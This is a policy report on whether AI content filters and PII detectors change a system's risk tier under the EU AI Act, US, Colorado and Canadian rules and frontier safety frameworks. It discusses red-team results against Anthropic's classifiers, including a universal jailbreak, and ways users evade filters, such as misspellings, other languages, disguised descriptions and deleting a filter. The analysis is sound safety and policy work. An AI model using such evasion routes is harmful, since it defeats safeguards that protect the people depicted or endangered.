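The strongest published case for filters comes from Anthropic, which built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude generates many example conversations from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what is not, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those conversations.

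Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Of these, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that Claude would otherwise have answered. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

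People were more successful than the automated test might suggest. Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic points out that the demonstration immediately told attackers whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know, and that the classifiers stayed the same all week.

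Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs. People searched each one for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
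| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the final design, the linear probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe can flag conversations on weaker evidence because flagged conversations go to the classifier instead of being refused outright.

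Anthropic measured the 0.050% rate while running the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference hardly matters here, because false alarms can't exceed total refusals. The filter wrongly blocks at most about one query in 2,000, a far lower rate than that of most filters in the independent benchmarks.

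The evidence on misses is good but less precise. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four, but if the final system were as weak as the first, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't quite true because testers learn as they go. The rate also measures how much work it takes to find a serious vulnerability rather than how often the filters miss, because most of the attempts were failed experiments.

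These results show that filters can be very effective against a narrow, well-defined harm when the developer trains them for that harm, controls the model they protect and pays people to attack them for more than a thousand hours. A general-purpose filter that a hospital buys and switches on meets none of these conditions. The classifiers were also not built to detect other kinds of harm, so a hospital that used Claude to write letters could not use these figures as evidence either.

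### Failures in live products

ChatGPT automatically blocks answers that a classifier identifies as violating its safety training, including answers about self-harm. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had failed some people in acute distress. It wrote that in some cases "content that should have been blocked wasn't", usually because the classifier had rated it as less severe than it was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

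The statement shows that a well-funded operator with real traffic to learn from can still set a threshold too high for one of the most serious harms its product can cause, and notice only after release. It doesn't give a number of failures or a miss rate, so we can't tell from it how common the failures were.

OpenAI also reported that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. It attributed this mainly to the model's safety training, which can weaken as a conversation grows. But a filter that scores one message at a time can also miss a series of messages that is alarming only as a whole. In a 2026 follow-up about new safety features, OpenAI still described recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

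*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is an outside study of a live system at Bluesky, a social network that moderates posts with software and human reviewers. Two of the researchers read posts and judged whether they were safe. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts it had acted against, a reasonable precision. They also judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts to be unsafe, and concluded that harmful posts were getting past both the software and the reviewers. Recall would be more useful than precision, but calculating it would require knowing what share of all posts Bluesky acts against.

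### Unfair decisions look harmless to a filter

Suppose the bank puts a content filter on its recruitment tool. The tool outputs an ordered list of application numbers with a short reason for each, such as "strong technical background" or "less relevant experience". Nothing in the list is abusive or prohibited, so any filter should pass it, even one with perfect recall.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications apply, and the tool shortlists 30 of the men and 15 of the women. That is a serious harm and possibly an unlawful one. But each of the 85 rejected women gets a low rank and a plausible reason, as do the 70 rejected men, so a filter that checks one output at a time can't detect the unfair difference between the groups.

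Neither benchmark tests for unfair decisions. Harsh and colleagues follow a NIST scheme that treats safety and fairness as separate categories, and they test only safety. The closest of the eleven categories in *BELLS-O* is hate speech, which covers what a text expresses about a group, not how a system treats its members. So an assessor could not use even the best score on either benchmark to judge the main risk of the bank's tool.

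The hospital's wrong insulin dose is a similar case. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers in their test were factually correct, because filters are meant to classify intent and type of content, not check facts. Harsh and colleagues did include health misinformation, and the 14 guard models caught 57% of it on average. But a filter can recognise a false claim about vaccines from general knowledge, while 40 units of insulin is a normal dose for some patients and dangerous for Olivia Hart.

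To find out whether its tool is unfair, the bank would have to compare how often the tool shortlists people from different groups. For that, it needs to know each applicant's sex or ethnic origin, or have a good estimate. If the bank has deleted the names and kept nothing else that indicates either, its PII filter will have made any unfairness harder to detect.

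## Rules that set the tier by what the system is for

The last premise of the argument for a lower tier is that the rule used to set the tier takes safeguards into account. Several important rules instead classify systems by their purpose, which a filter rarely changes. The main example is Article 6 of the EU AI Act, which determines whether a system is high-risk.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

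Article 6 contains two routes to high-risk classification, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain in detail. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most AI systems in those areas do not match any use on the list.

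The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The bank's tool does the last two.

The hospital's assistant is harder to place. Olivia Hart's hospital is in England, outside the EU, but suppose a hospital in Ireland used the same software. Annex III covers some uses close to medicine, such as sorting emergency calls, but not drafting letters. The product route could apply if the provider marketed the assistant as a way to choose insulin doses, because Annex I includes medical devices. As a tool for writing letters, it probably isn't high-risk under the Act. In that case, there is no high-risk classification under the Act for its filters to lower, whatever tier the hospital's own scheme puts it in.

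The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### What the Commission's draft adds

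The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months later than expected, and took comments until 23 July. No final version appears to exist as of early December, and it is unclear when one will come. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt it by the end of 2026, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from a law firm, states that there is no formal timetable. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them.

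Under the draft, the tier depends on the system's intended purpose. This is the use for which the provider offers the system, including the context and conditions of use, judged from the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documentation. For Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", so the test is whether it includes a listed use.

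The draft applies this to human oversight, the safeguard that providers most often cite. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person checking the output doesn't change what the system is for. The high-risk tier requires oversight, so a provider can't use it as a reason to leave that tier. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), written by lawyers, gives the same interpretation of the draft and tells companies that there is no exemption for keeping a human in the loop.

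### The four conditions of the derogation

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier through the derogation in Article 6(3) if the provider shows that it meets at least one of four conditions. For each condition, the table gives one example that the European Commission accepts and one that goes beyond the condition.

| Condition | Accepted | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
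| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing a decision with earlier ones, for a person to review | Inferring criteria from old decisions and using them to propose a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

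In each of the accepted examples, the system doesn't materially influence the outcome. For instance, confirming that an applicant belongs to the bar association is a procedural task because the answer is yes or no and a person follows up any problem.

The Commission considers the four conditions exhaustive and reads them narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. There is no separate assessment of how much risk the system poses. A system that meets a condition can qualify even if some risk remains, but showing that the risk is low is not enough. A vendor's evidence about a filter's recall is therefore not enough on its own, because it is only evidence that the risk is low.

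The provider makes this assessment itself. Its written record should describe the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies, and why the system does no profiling (explained below). None of these items concerns how well a safeguard works. Regulators can ask for the record at any time, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

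At this stage, human involvement can help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, for example because a person does all the evaluating. But the provider can't get the exemption simply by requiring someone to review the output.

### Does the same reasoning apply to filters?

The draft's general rules for Annex III and its guidance on recruitment do not include PII detectors or content filters as a reason to change a high-risk classification. Safeguards appear there only in the discussion of practices that the Act bans, which remain unlawful whatever safeguards the provider adds. Applying the Commission's point about human oversight to filters is therefore an inference.

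The case for treating filters like human involvement is strong. The Commission ignores human involvement because it can't change the system's purpose, and neither can software that masks names. The derogation also has no step that takes a filter's recall into account. And EU lawmakers can make a rule depend on safeguards when they want to, as they did in 2026 with a new ban on certain systems that can produce sexual images of people without their consent.

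Article 6(3) of the Act opens by exempting systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the Commission reads the four conditions as defining what those words mean. On that reading, a provider can't qualify for the exemption just by arguing that a good enough filter removes any significant risk. A court might read the words more generously, but relying on that would be risky because the only official interpretation available contradicts it.

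Masking is one of the "conditions of use" that form part of the intended purpose, but this doesn't help the provider much. If the instructions require masked CVs, the intended purpose becomes ranking applicants from masked CVs, which is still evaluating candidates.

A filter could affect the tier if it changed what the system does. Suppose the software company added an output control that blocked every score, ranking and recommendation, so that recruiters received only reformatted CVs. The system might then qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, because it would no longer evaluate anyone. But the company would have removed the feature the bank is paying for.

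None of the four current conditions in Article 6(3) is about filters, but the European Commission has the power to add conditions and could one day add one that is.

### Ranking applicants without their names

The software company's PII detector hides applicants' names from the bank's tool, but the tool still ranks the applicants. With or without the detector, it analyses applications and evaluates candidates, so it is on the list in Annex III.

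One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles the bank's tool. The system in the example compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores and a ranking, such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can overrule it, but the ranking is a main input to their decision, so the system is high-risk. A hiring tool counts as high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by moving some applicants up the list, even if it doesn't decide who gets the job.

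The reasons for putting recruitment on the list also cover much more than names. The Commission says that recruitment is the main way into the labour market, that a decision at this stage can affect someone's career and income, and that employers know much more than applicants do. The Act's preamble also cites the risk of repeating past discrimination against women, certain age groups, disabled people and others. Masking names does not protect a disabled applicant whom the tool marks down for a two-year gap in employment.

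Making the PII detector a separate AI system would not exempt the ranking tool that it feeds. The Commission assesses connected systems as a whole when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, to stop providers from escaping the rules by splitting a system up. The detector itself might well qualify for the derogation, because masking names is probably a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Commission allows the derogation for a system that organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search, which seems at least as influential.

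The company could leave the high-risk tier by selling only the searchable database, whether or not the software masked names.

### Without personal data, is there still profiling?

The best argument for giving the PII detector some legal effect concerns profiling. A system that profiles people can never use the derogation, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements:

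1. the processing is automated,
2. it uses personal data, and
3. its aim is to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

Profiling requires all three elements. If the PII detector removed all personal data, the second would be missing and the tool would not be profiling anyone. The company could then argue that it can again use the derogation.

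The first problem with this argument is that a CV without a name is still personal data while the bank is using it to choose whom to interview, as the GDPR discussion explained. The tool also evaluates each applicant's suitability for a job, so all three elements are present.

The second problem would remain even if the CVs were truly anonymous. The derogation works like this:

exempt = (at least one of the four conditions) and (no profiling)

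Removing the personal data could stop the tool from profiling people, but the tool would still have to meet one of the four conditions, and ranking candidates meets none of them. The Commission makes the same point about targeted job advertisements. A system that places them by profiling is always high-risk, but one that doesn't use profiling is still high-risk if it meaningfully affects who gets access to jobs.

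The argument is stronger for a system that already meets one of the conditions. Suppose the bank bought a second tool that checks its past hiring decisions for signs of bias. The Commission lists such a system as exempt. The system in its example uses anonymised CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes, looks only at finished decisions and assesses no identifiable applicant or recruiter. In a contrasting example, a system looks for unusual decisions before recruitment is complete and is high-risk because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

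Removing personal data could help keep the bias-checking tool out of the high-risk tier. The bank shouldn't rely on a PII detector alone, because interview notes are full of details that can identify people even after masking. Designing the tool to evaluate no individual would be safer. The third element would then be missing too, and a name left in the notes would not by itself turn the check into profiling. Another of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks officials' past decisions on eligibility, supports this approach. The Commission concludes, without mentioning anonymisation, that the tool does no profiling.

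### A filter as evidence that a use is excluded

The intended purpose is harder to establish for a general-purpose product. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can summarise documents, write emails and answer questions, but could also rank CVs if asked. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on whether ranking CVs is part of its intended purpose.

The European Commission considers high-risk uses part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

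The office assistant's provider could train a content filter to recognise requests to rank or score job applicants, and have the assistant refuse them. The provider would also describe this in the instructions and technical documentation, and keep recruitment out of its advertising. The filter would then be evidence that the exclusion is real and would make the excluded use less feasible. The draft doesn't discuss filters in this role either, so this is another inference, but it fits the Commission's demand for concrete limits.

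In this case, the filter's miss rate bears on the provider's claim that the assistant isn't intended for ranking applicants, not on whether it ranks them safely. The Act distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a few requests that get past the filter wouldn't necessarily change the intended purpose. But if the filter missed half of all plainly worded requests, a regulator could reasonably doubt that the provider was serious about excluding that use. No filter would support the provider's claim if its website advertised faster shortlisting.

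A customer might also remove the limit. If the bank switched off the filter and used the office assistant to rank applicants, it would change the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the bank could then take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

None of this helps the company that sells the ranking tool. It can't exclude the use that it sells the tool for.

### Federal categories in the United States

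US federal agencies were sorting computer systems in a similar way long before the current AI rules. Under FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, an agency considers how much damage would follow if the information in a system leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. It rates each of these (confidentiality, integrity and availability) as low, moderate or high. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest rating:

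system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The agency chooses its security controls after this step, and the level determines the minimum set, so counting the controls when setting the level would be circular.

Masking can still affect a FIPS 199 rating, because it can change what information the system holds. Suppose a federal veterans' hospital used the letter-writing assistant and rated it moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. If another system masked the notes first, the assistant would hold less sensitive text, and its confidentiality rating might fall to low. But someone who altered a dose in a letter could kill a patient, so the integrity rating and the system's overall level would stay high.

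In M-25-21, an April 2025 memo to federal agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget defined AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. High-impact AI needed safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. If an agency relied mainly on the ranking from a tool like the bank's, the tool could meet this definition with or without names, because the definition depends on how much the decision relies on the output and how much the decision affects people.

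### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a law with a "high-risk" tier, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as focused on transparency and consumer rights. The replacement has only two categories, tools it covers and tools it doesn't.

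Colorado's law applies to technology that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The output must "materially influence" a decision about something important, such as employment, housing, lending or health care. Whoever uses such a tool must notify the people concerned, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and let them request human review. WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the old one's annual impact assessments and risk management programmes, so a company has less to gain from falling outside the new law.

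The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The state published a draft of the detailed rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the deadline. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber points out that this promise doesn't bind anyone later.

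The bank's tool would be covered if the bank used it on applicants in Colorado, because its ranking influences who gets a job. How well the PII detector works doesn't change that. But the law applies only to a tool that "processes personal data", so the tool would fall outside the law altogether if the company proved that the CVs contained no personal data. In the EU, the same proof would only remove the bar on profiling.

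The argument still looks weak for the bank, for much the same reasons as under the GDPR. The bank has to link the ranking back to applicants, and the detector has to read their names. A regulator could treat the detector and the ranking tool as one technology that processes personal data. The argument would be more plausible for a tool that received only statistics about large groups, but such a tool couldn't rank applicants.

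The original version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) exempted a general chatbot only if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for important decisions about people and a use policy prohibited using its output for them. Lawmakers later amended the bill, so the final wording may differ. Under both the original version and the Commission's position, a written prohibition is not enough. A filter that refuses to rank applicants would be useful evidence of how the company had configured its chatbot.

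Under California's rules, which take effect on the same day, a safeguard can change a system's status because the rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who met all three requirements could take the bank's tool out of California's rules but wouldn't change its tier in the EU. Masking the names wouldn't make the recruiter's review more likely to meet those requirements.

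## Rules that give credit for safeguards

A filter probably can't take the bank's ranking tool out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. But for certain other systems, a filter can now determine whether the Act allows them on the market. Canada's federal government and the largest AI developers also give safeguards a formal role, in different ways.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. They prohibit offering or using AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or that makes realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

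The immediate background was a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Commission and regulators in the UK and Ireland opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. In the preamble to the new regulation, European Union lawmakers also cite the spread of "nudification" apps, which alter ordinary photos to make people appear nude.

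Grok is a general assistant, and a ban on tools made for nudification would have missed it. Lawmakers therefore wrote a test with two branches for providers:

banned = (making such material is the intended purpose) or (such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and the safeguards are inadequate)

An app that its provider offers for undressing strangers is illegal under the first branch, however many filters it has. Under the second branch, safeguards can determine whether a product is legal.

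Suppose a clothing retailer offers an app that shows shoppers wearing its clothes. The app's purpose is lawful, and the preamble lists try-on apps among the uses the ban doesn't cover, as long as they expose no intimate parts. But someone could upload a photo of a colleague and ask for a transparent dress. If the app regularly produces such images, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the retailer needs safeguards. A single odd image that nobody can reproduce probably wouldn't meet the test.

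### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The second branch concerns whether the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the material. Recital 12, in the preamble, explains the phrase and lists measures that include filters, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

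"Demonstrably" means that the retailer must have evidence. A filter vendor's score on a public benchmark would be weak evidence, because the benchmark probably contains few requests for transparent dresses. The state of the art also advances, so a filter that is adequate this winter may fall short in two years even if it performs just as well.

The retailer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the filter. Someone whose request for a nude image is blocked will try a misspelling, another language or an innocent-sounding description of very thin fabric. Good recall on plainly worded requests is therefore not enough, as the earlier tests of disguised requests showed.

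Workarounds that require "significant technical modification" don't count against the provider. Retraining a model to remove its refusals might well qualify. It is less clear whether removing a separate filter does. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download with a filter alongside it, a user may be able to remove the filter by deleting a line of code. If that isn't a significant modification, the developer would get little credit for the filter and more for refusal training, which changes the model itself.

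Providers also have to respond when safeguards fail, so the retailer must correct misuse once it sees or hears about it. A company that runs its system through a website can monitor for abuse and fix the filter for everyone, whereas a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. Ignoring reports of missed images could make the system illegal, although a missed image doesn't automatically do so.

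Even with better recall, a content filter can't detect consent, because a nude image of someone who agreed to it can look exactly like one of someone who didn't. The retailer can block all nudity, but under recital 12, a provider whose system is meant to make intimate images of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

### Why there is no pass mark

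Neither Article 5 nor the preamble sets a maximum miss rate. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 would accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital is only an aid to interpretation, but it suggests that lawmakers didn't expect perfect safeguards.

Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a minimum score for filters. The same filter can score very differently on two benchmarks, so a minimum would mean little unless the law also specified the benchmark. Providers could then tune their filters to that benchmark, and attackers would switch to methods it didn't cover.

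The drawback is that a provider whose filter catches 97% of attempts can't tell from the rule's text whether that is enough. Fines for getting it wrong can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers may get more detail after the rule has taken effect.

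Measuring the miss rate is also legally delicate when the material is child sexual abuse imagery, because a tester who finds a miss has generated an illegal image. Recital 13 allows the use of a system for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack it, and for other evaluation of whether it complies with the ban, but only if national law provides a defence for people who handle such material legitimately. A provider would need to check that before running any test.

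### What the filter gains its owner

A good filter only takes the retailer's app out of the banned category. The app then belongs in whatever tier it would have been in without the ban. If a provider sold an image generator for a high-risk use, stopping it from making nude images wouldn't reduce the provider's high-risk duties.

Businesses and individuals who use an AI system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the prohibited material, regardless of how good its filter is. A photographer can therefore legally retouch landscapes with a tool whose poor filter puts its provider in breach. Someone who bypasses an excellent filter to make a fake nude image of a colleague breaks the ban, even if the provider has complied fully.

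It is too early to know how strictly regulators will apply the safeguards test. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and people can complain to them or go to court. The week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported. The day after it began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Sites like these presumably fail the first branch of the test, so their continued availability reflects slow enforcement and is not evidence of how good a filter has to be.

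### Canada's points system

Canada's federal departments have to fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, when they automate administrative decisions. As updated in May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk areas with the most points available are the system's data, at up to 55, and its impact on people, at up to 52.

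The risk questions produce a raw score. The department can deduct 15% from that score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Higher levels require more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

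Suppose a Canadian department recruits staff with the same ranking tool as the bank, and its raw score is 95 points. (The score is made up.) Without the deduction, the calculation is

95 / 169 = 56%, which is Level III.

With it, the calculation is

(95 × 0.85) / 169 = 48%, which is Level II.

This is a real tier downgrade, and the department gets it because of its safeguards. But the deduction lowers the level only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary.

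| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 43–49 | II | I |
| 85–99 | III | II |
| 127–149 | IV | III |

(Depending on how the tool rounds percentages, the ends of these ranges could shift by a point.)

At any other score, the deduction does not change the level. A system with 110 points stays at Level III even if the department has every safeguard on the form. One with 150 or more ends up at or very near the bottom of Level IV at best, and no system can drop two levels. The design therefore limits the harm an undeserved deduction can do, but it also gives the department with the 110-point system little reward for good safeguards.

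### Why a PII detector can't earn the deduction alone

A department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to reach 80%. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, and only one is specifically about removing identifiers. The others cover matters such as audit trails, bias testing, consultation, security and how people can challenge a decision. The 37 questions outside the consultation section are worth 67 points in total, an average of slightly under two each. If the question about identifiers has a typical weight, a PII detector would earn the department about two of the 62 points.

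Those two points could still decide whether a department that already had 60 or 61 gets the deduction. But a department can miss 15 points and still get the full deduction, so one that did well elsewhere could get it without a PII detector.

The deduction applies whether or not the safeguards address the system's main risk. A ranking tool might score highly because its decisions are hard to reverse, while the department earns its mitigation points mostly from audit trails and privacy work. The whole raw score would still fall by 15%, including the points for hard-to-reverse decisions. One could defend this as a reward for running a careful programme overall, and a department can't collect 62 points by installing one piece of software. But the deduction is a very crude estimate of how much risk remains.

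### A yes-or-no question about de-identification

On the form, the department states whether it will de-identify any personal information "at any point in the lifecycle" and, if so, describes its method. For this question, the department does not have to report the detector's recall, the kinds of identifier the detector misses or whether anyone could still identify the people.

Two departments could therefore give the same answer even if their protections differ greatly. One might run three detectors over every CV and have people check a sample, while the other masks email addresses in its logs once a year. Both de-identify some personal information at some point. A careful reader would notice the difference in the written description, but it wouldn't necessarily change the score. There is no specific question about content filters.

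Other questions on the form come closer to measurement. They cover whether the department has assessed the system's performance for different groups of people, and whether anyone monitors that performance over time. Another question, particularly relevant to the ranking tool, is whether the department has evaluated if the system's variables could be proxies for protected characteristics, as the women's football club on a CV would be.

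The form's handling of unknown answers is less reassuring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an uncertain safeguard earns few or no points. But for risk questions, it gives a department that hasn't investigated a risk a lower raw score than one that has looked and found it.

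A PII detector could also affect the raw score directly. The form asks whether the system uses personal information as input, and what the highest security classification of that input is. If the department decided that masked CVs contained no personal information, it could answer no to the first question and perhaps give a lower classification for the second. Both questions are in the data section, where the average question is worth more than three points, and the department wouldn't have to meet the 80% threshold to benefit from a lower raw score. Answering no would be hard to justify for CVs that the department still has to link to applicants. An assessor should check this part of the form first, because the filter's benefit here doesn't look like credit for a safeguard.

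### Promised safeguards and later failures

Departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, so many of the mitigation questions are about what they will do. A planned safeguard can therefore earn points before anyone has built it. Departments must complete the form again before the system goes into production, to confirm that their answers match what they built, and then publish the result. They must be ready to provide documents as evidence, but only have to provide them on request.

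Publishing the answers lets outsiders challenge them, which most private tier schemes don't allow. But an outsider who reads that a department de-identifies its data won't learn how often the detector fails unless the department chooses to disclose it.

Once the form has set the level, the safeguards required at that level can't lower it. Otherwise a Level III system could drop to Level II by following the Level III rules, and then no longer have to follow them. To change the level, a department has to complete a new assessment with updated information. It must do so on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

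A filter failure doesn't automatically change the score. If the department discovers that its detector has been missing a third of the names, it can still answer yes, because it still de-identifies personal information, and it keeps the same points. Other duties, such as monitoring outcomes, might require it to fix the detector. Under the EU's new ban, by contrast, correcting known misuse is part of the test for whether the system remains legal.

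### Frontier developers keep the two judgments apart

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, have written their own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's are called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's are called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies revise these documents, so the rules can differ between versions.

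The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed something very close to a tier downgrade. OpenAI scored a model's risk before and after safeguards, and could release the model if the second score was medium or lower. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might score high before safeguards and, with good enough filters, medium after them.

The April 2025 version dropped that arrangement, and the level now depends on capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if, for instance, it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then has to decide separately whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. It may release a High model because the filter is excellent, but the filter doesn't lower the model's level. A second threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development.

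Keeping the two judgments apart helps protect the model from theft. Someone who steals the model can run it without the filter and use its full capabilities. A company that had relabelled the model as Medium might also have relaxed its security. Under the 2025 framework, a High model needs strong protection against theft however well its filters perform.

Anthropic's policy had the same basic structure in version 2.2, from May 2025. The company tested models without the safety training that might hide what they could do, and it required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Those safeguards included the constitutional classifiers described earlier, which were a condition of releasing the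 model at that level. Anthropic didn't use them to argue for a lower level.

### What the developers accept as proof

Anthropic's version 2.2 required the company to map out how people might misuse the model, build several layers of defence and have testers attack them. The tests had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. This is a stricter standard than good recall on a benchmark, because it depends on what a determined person can achieve over many attempts.

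OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a safeguards report that covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, and the evidence that those measures work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Neither company set a general limit on how often a filter may miss.

The documents also differed on what Anthropic must do when safeguards fall short. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that it would find and fix successful attacks quickly. If it couldn't put adequate protection in place, even temporarily, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. The third version, from February 2026, weakened this by no longer committing Anthropic to hold back unilaterally whenever safeguards are inadequate. It relies more on regular public risk reports.

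OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to say publicly that it had made the change. A filter that had been inadequate could then become good enough for release, even if its miss rate stayed the same.

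Both companies judge their own evidence, much as a provider does when it claims the derogation, and both lose money if they delay a release. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

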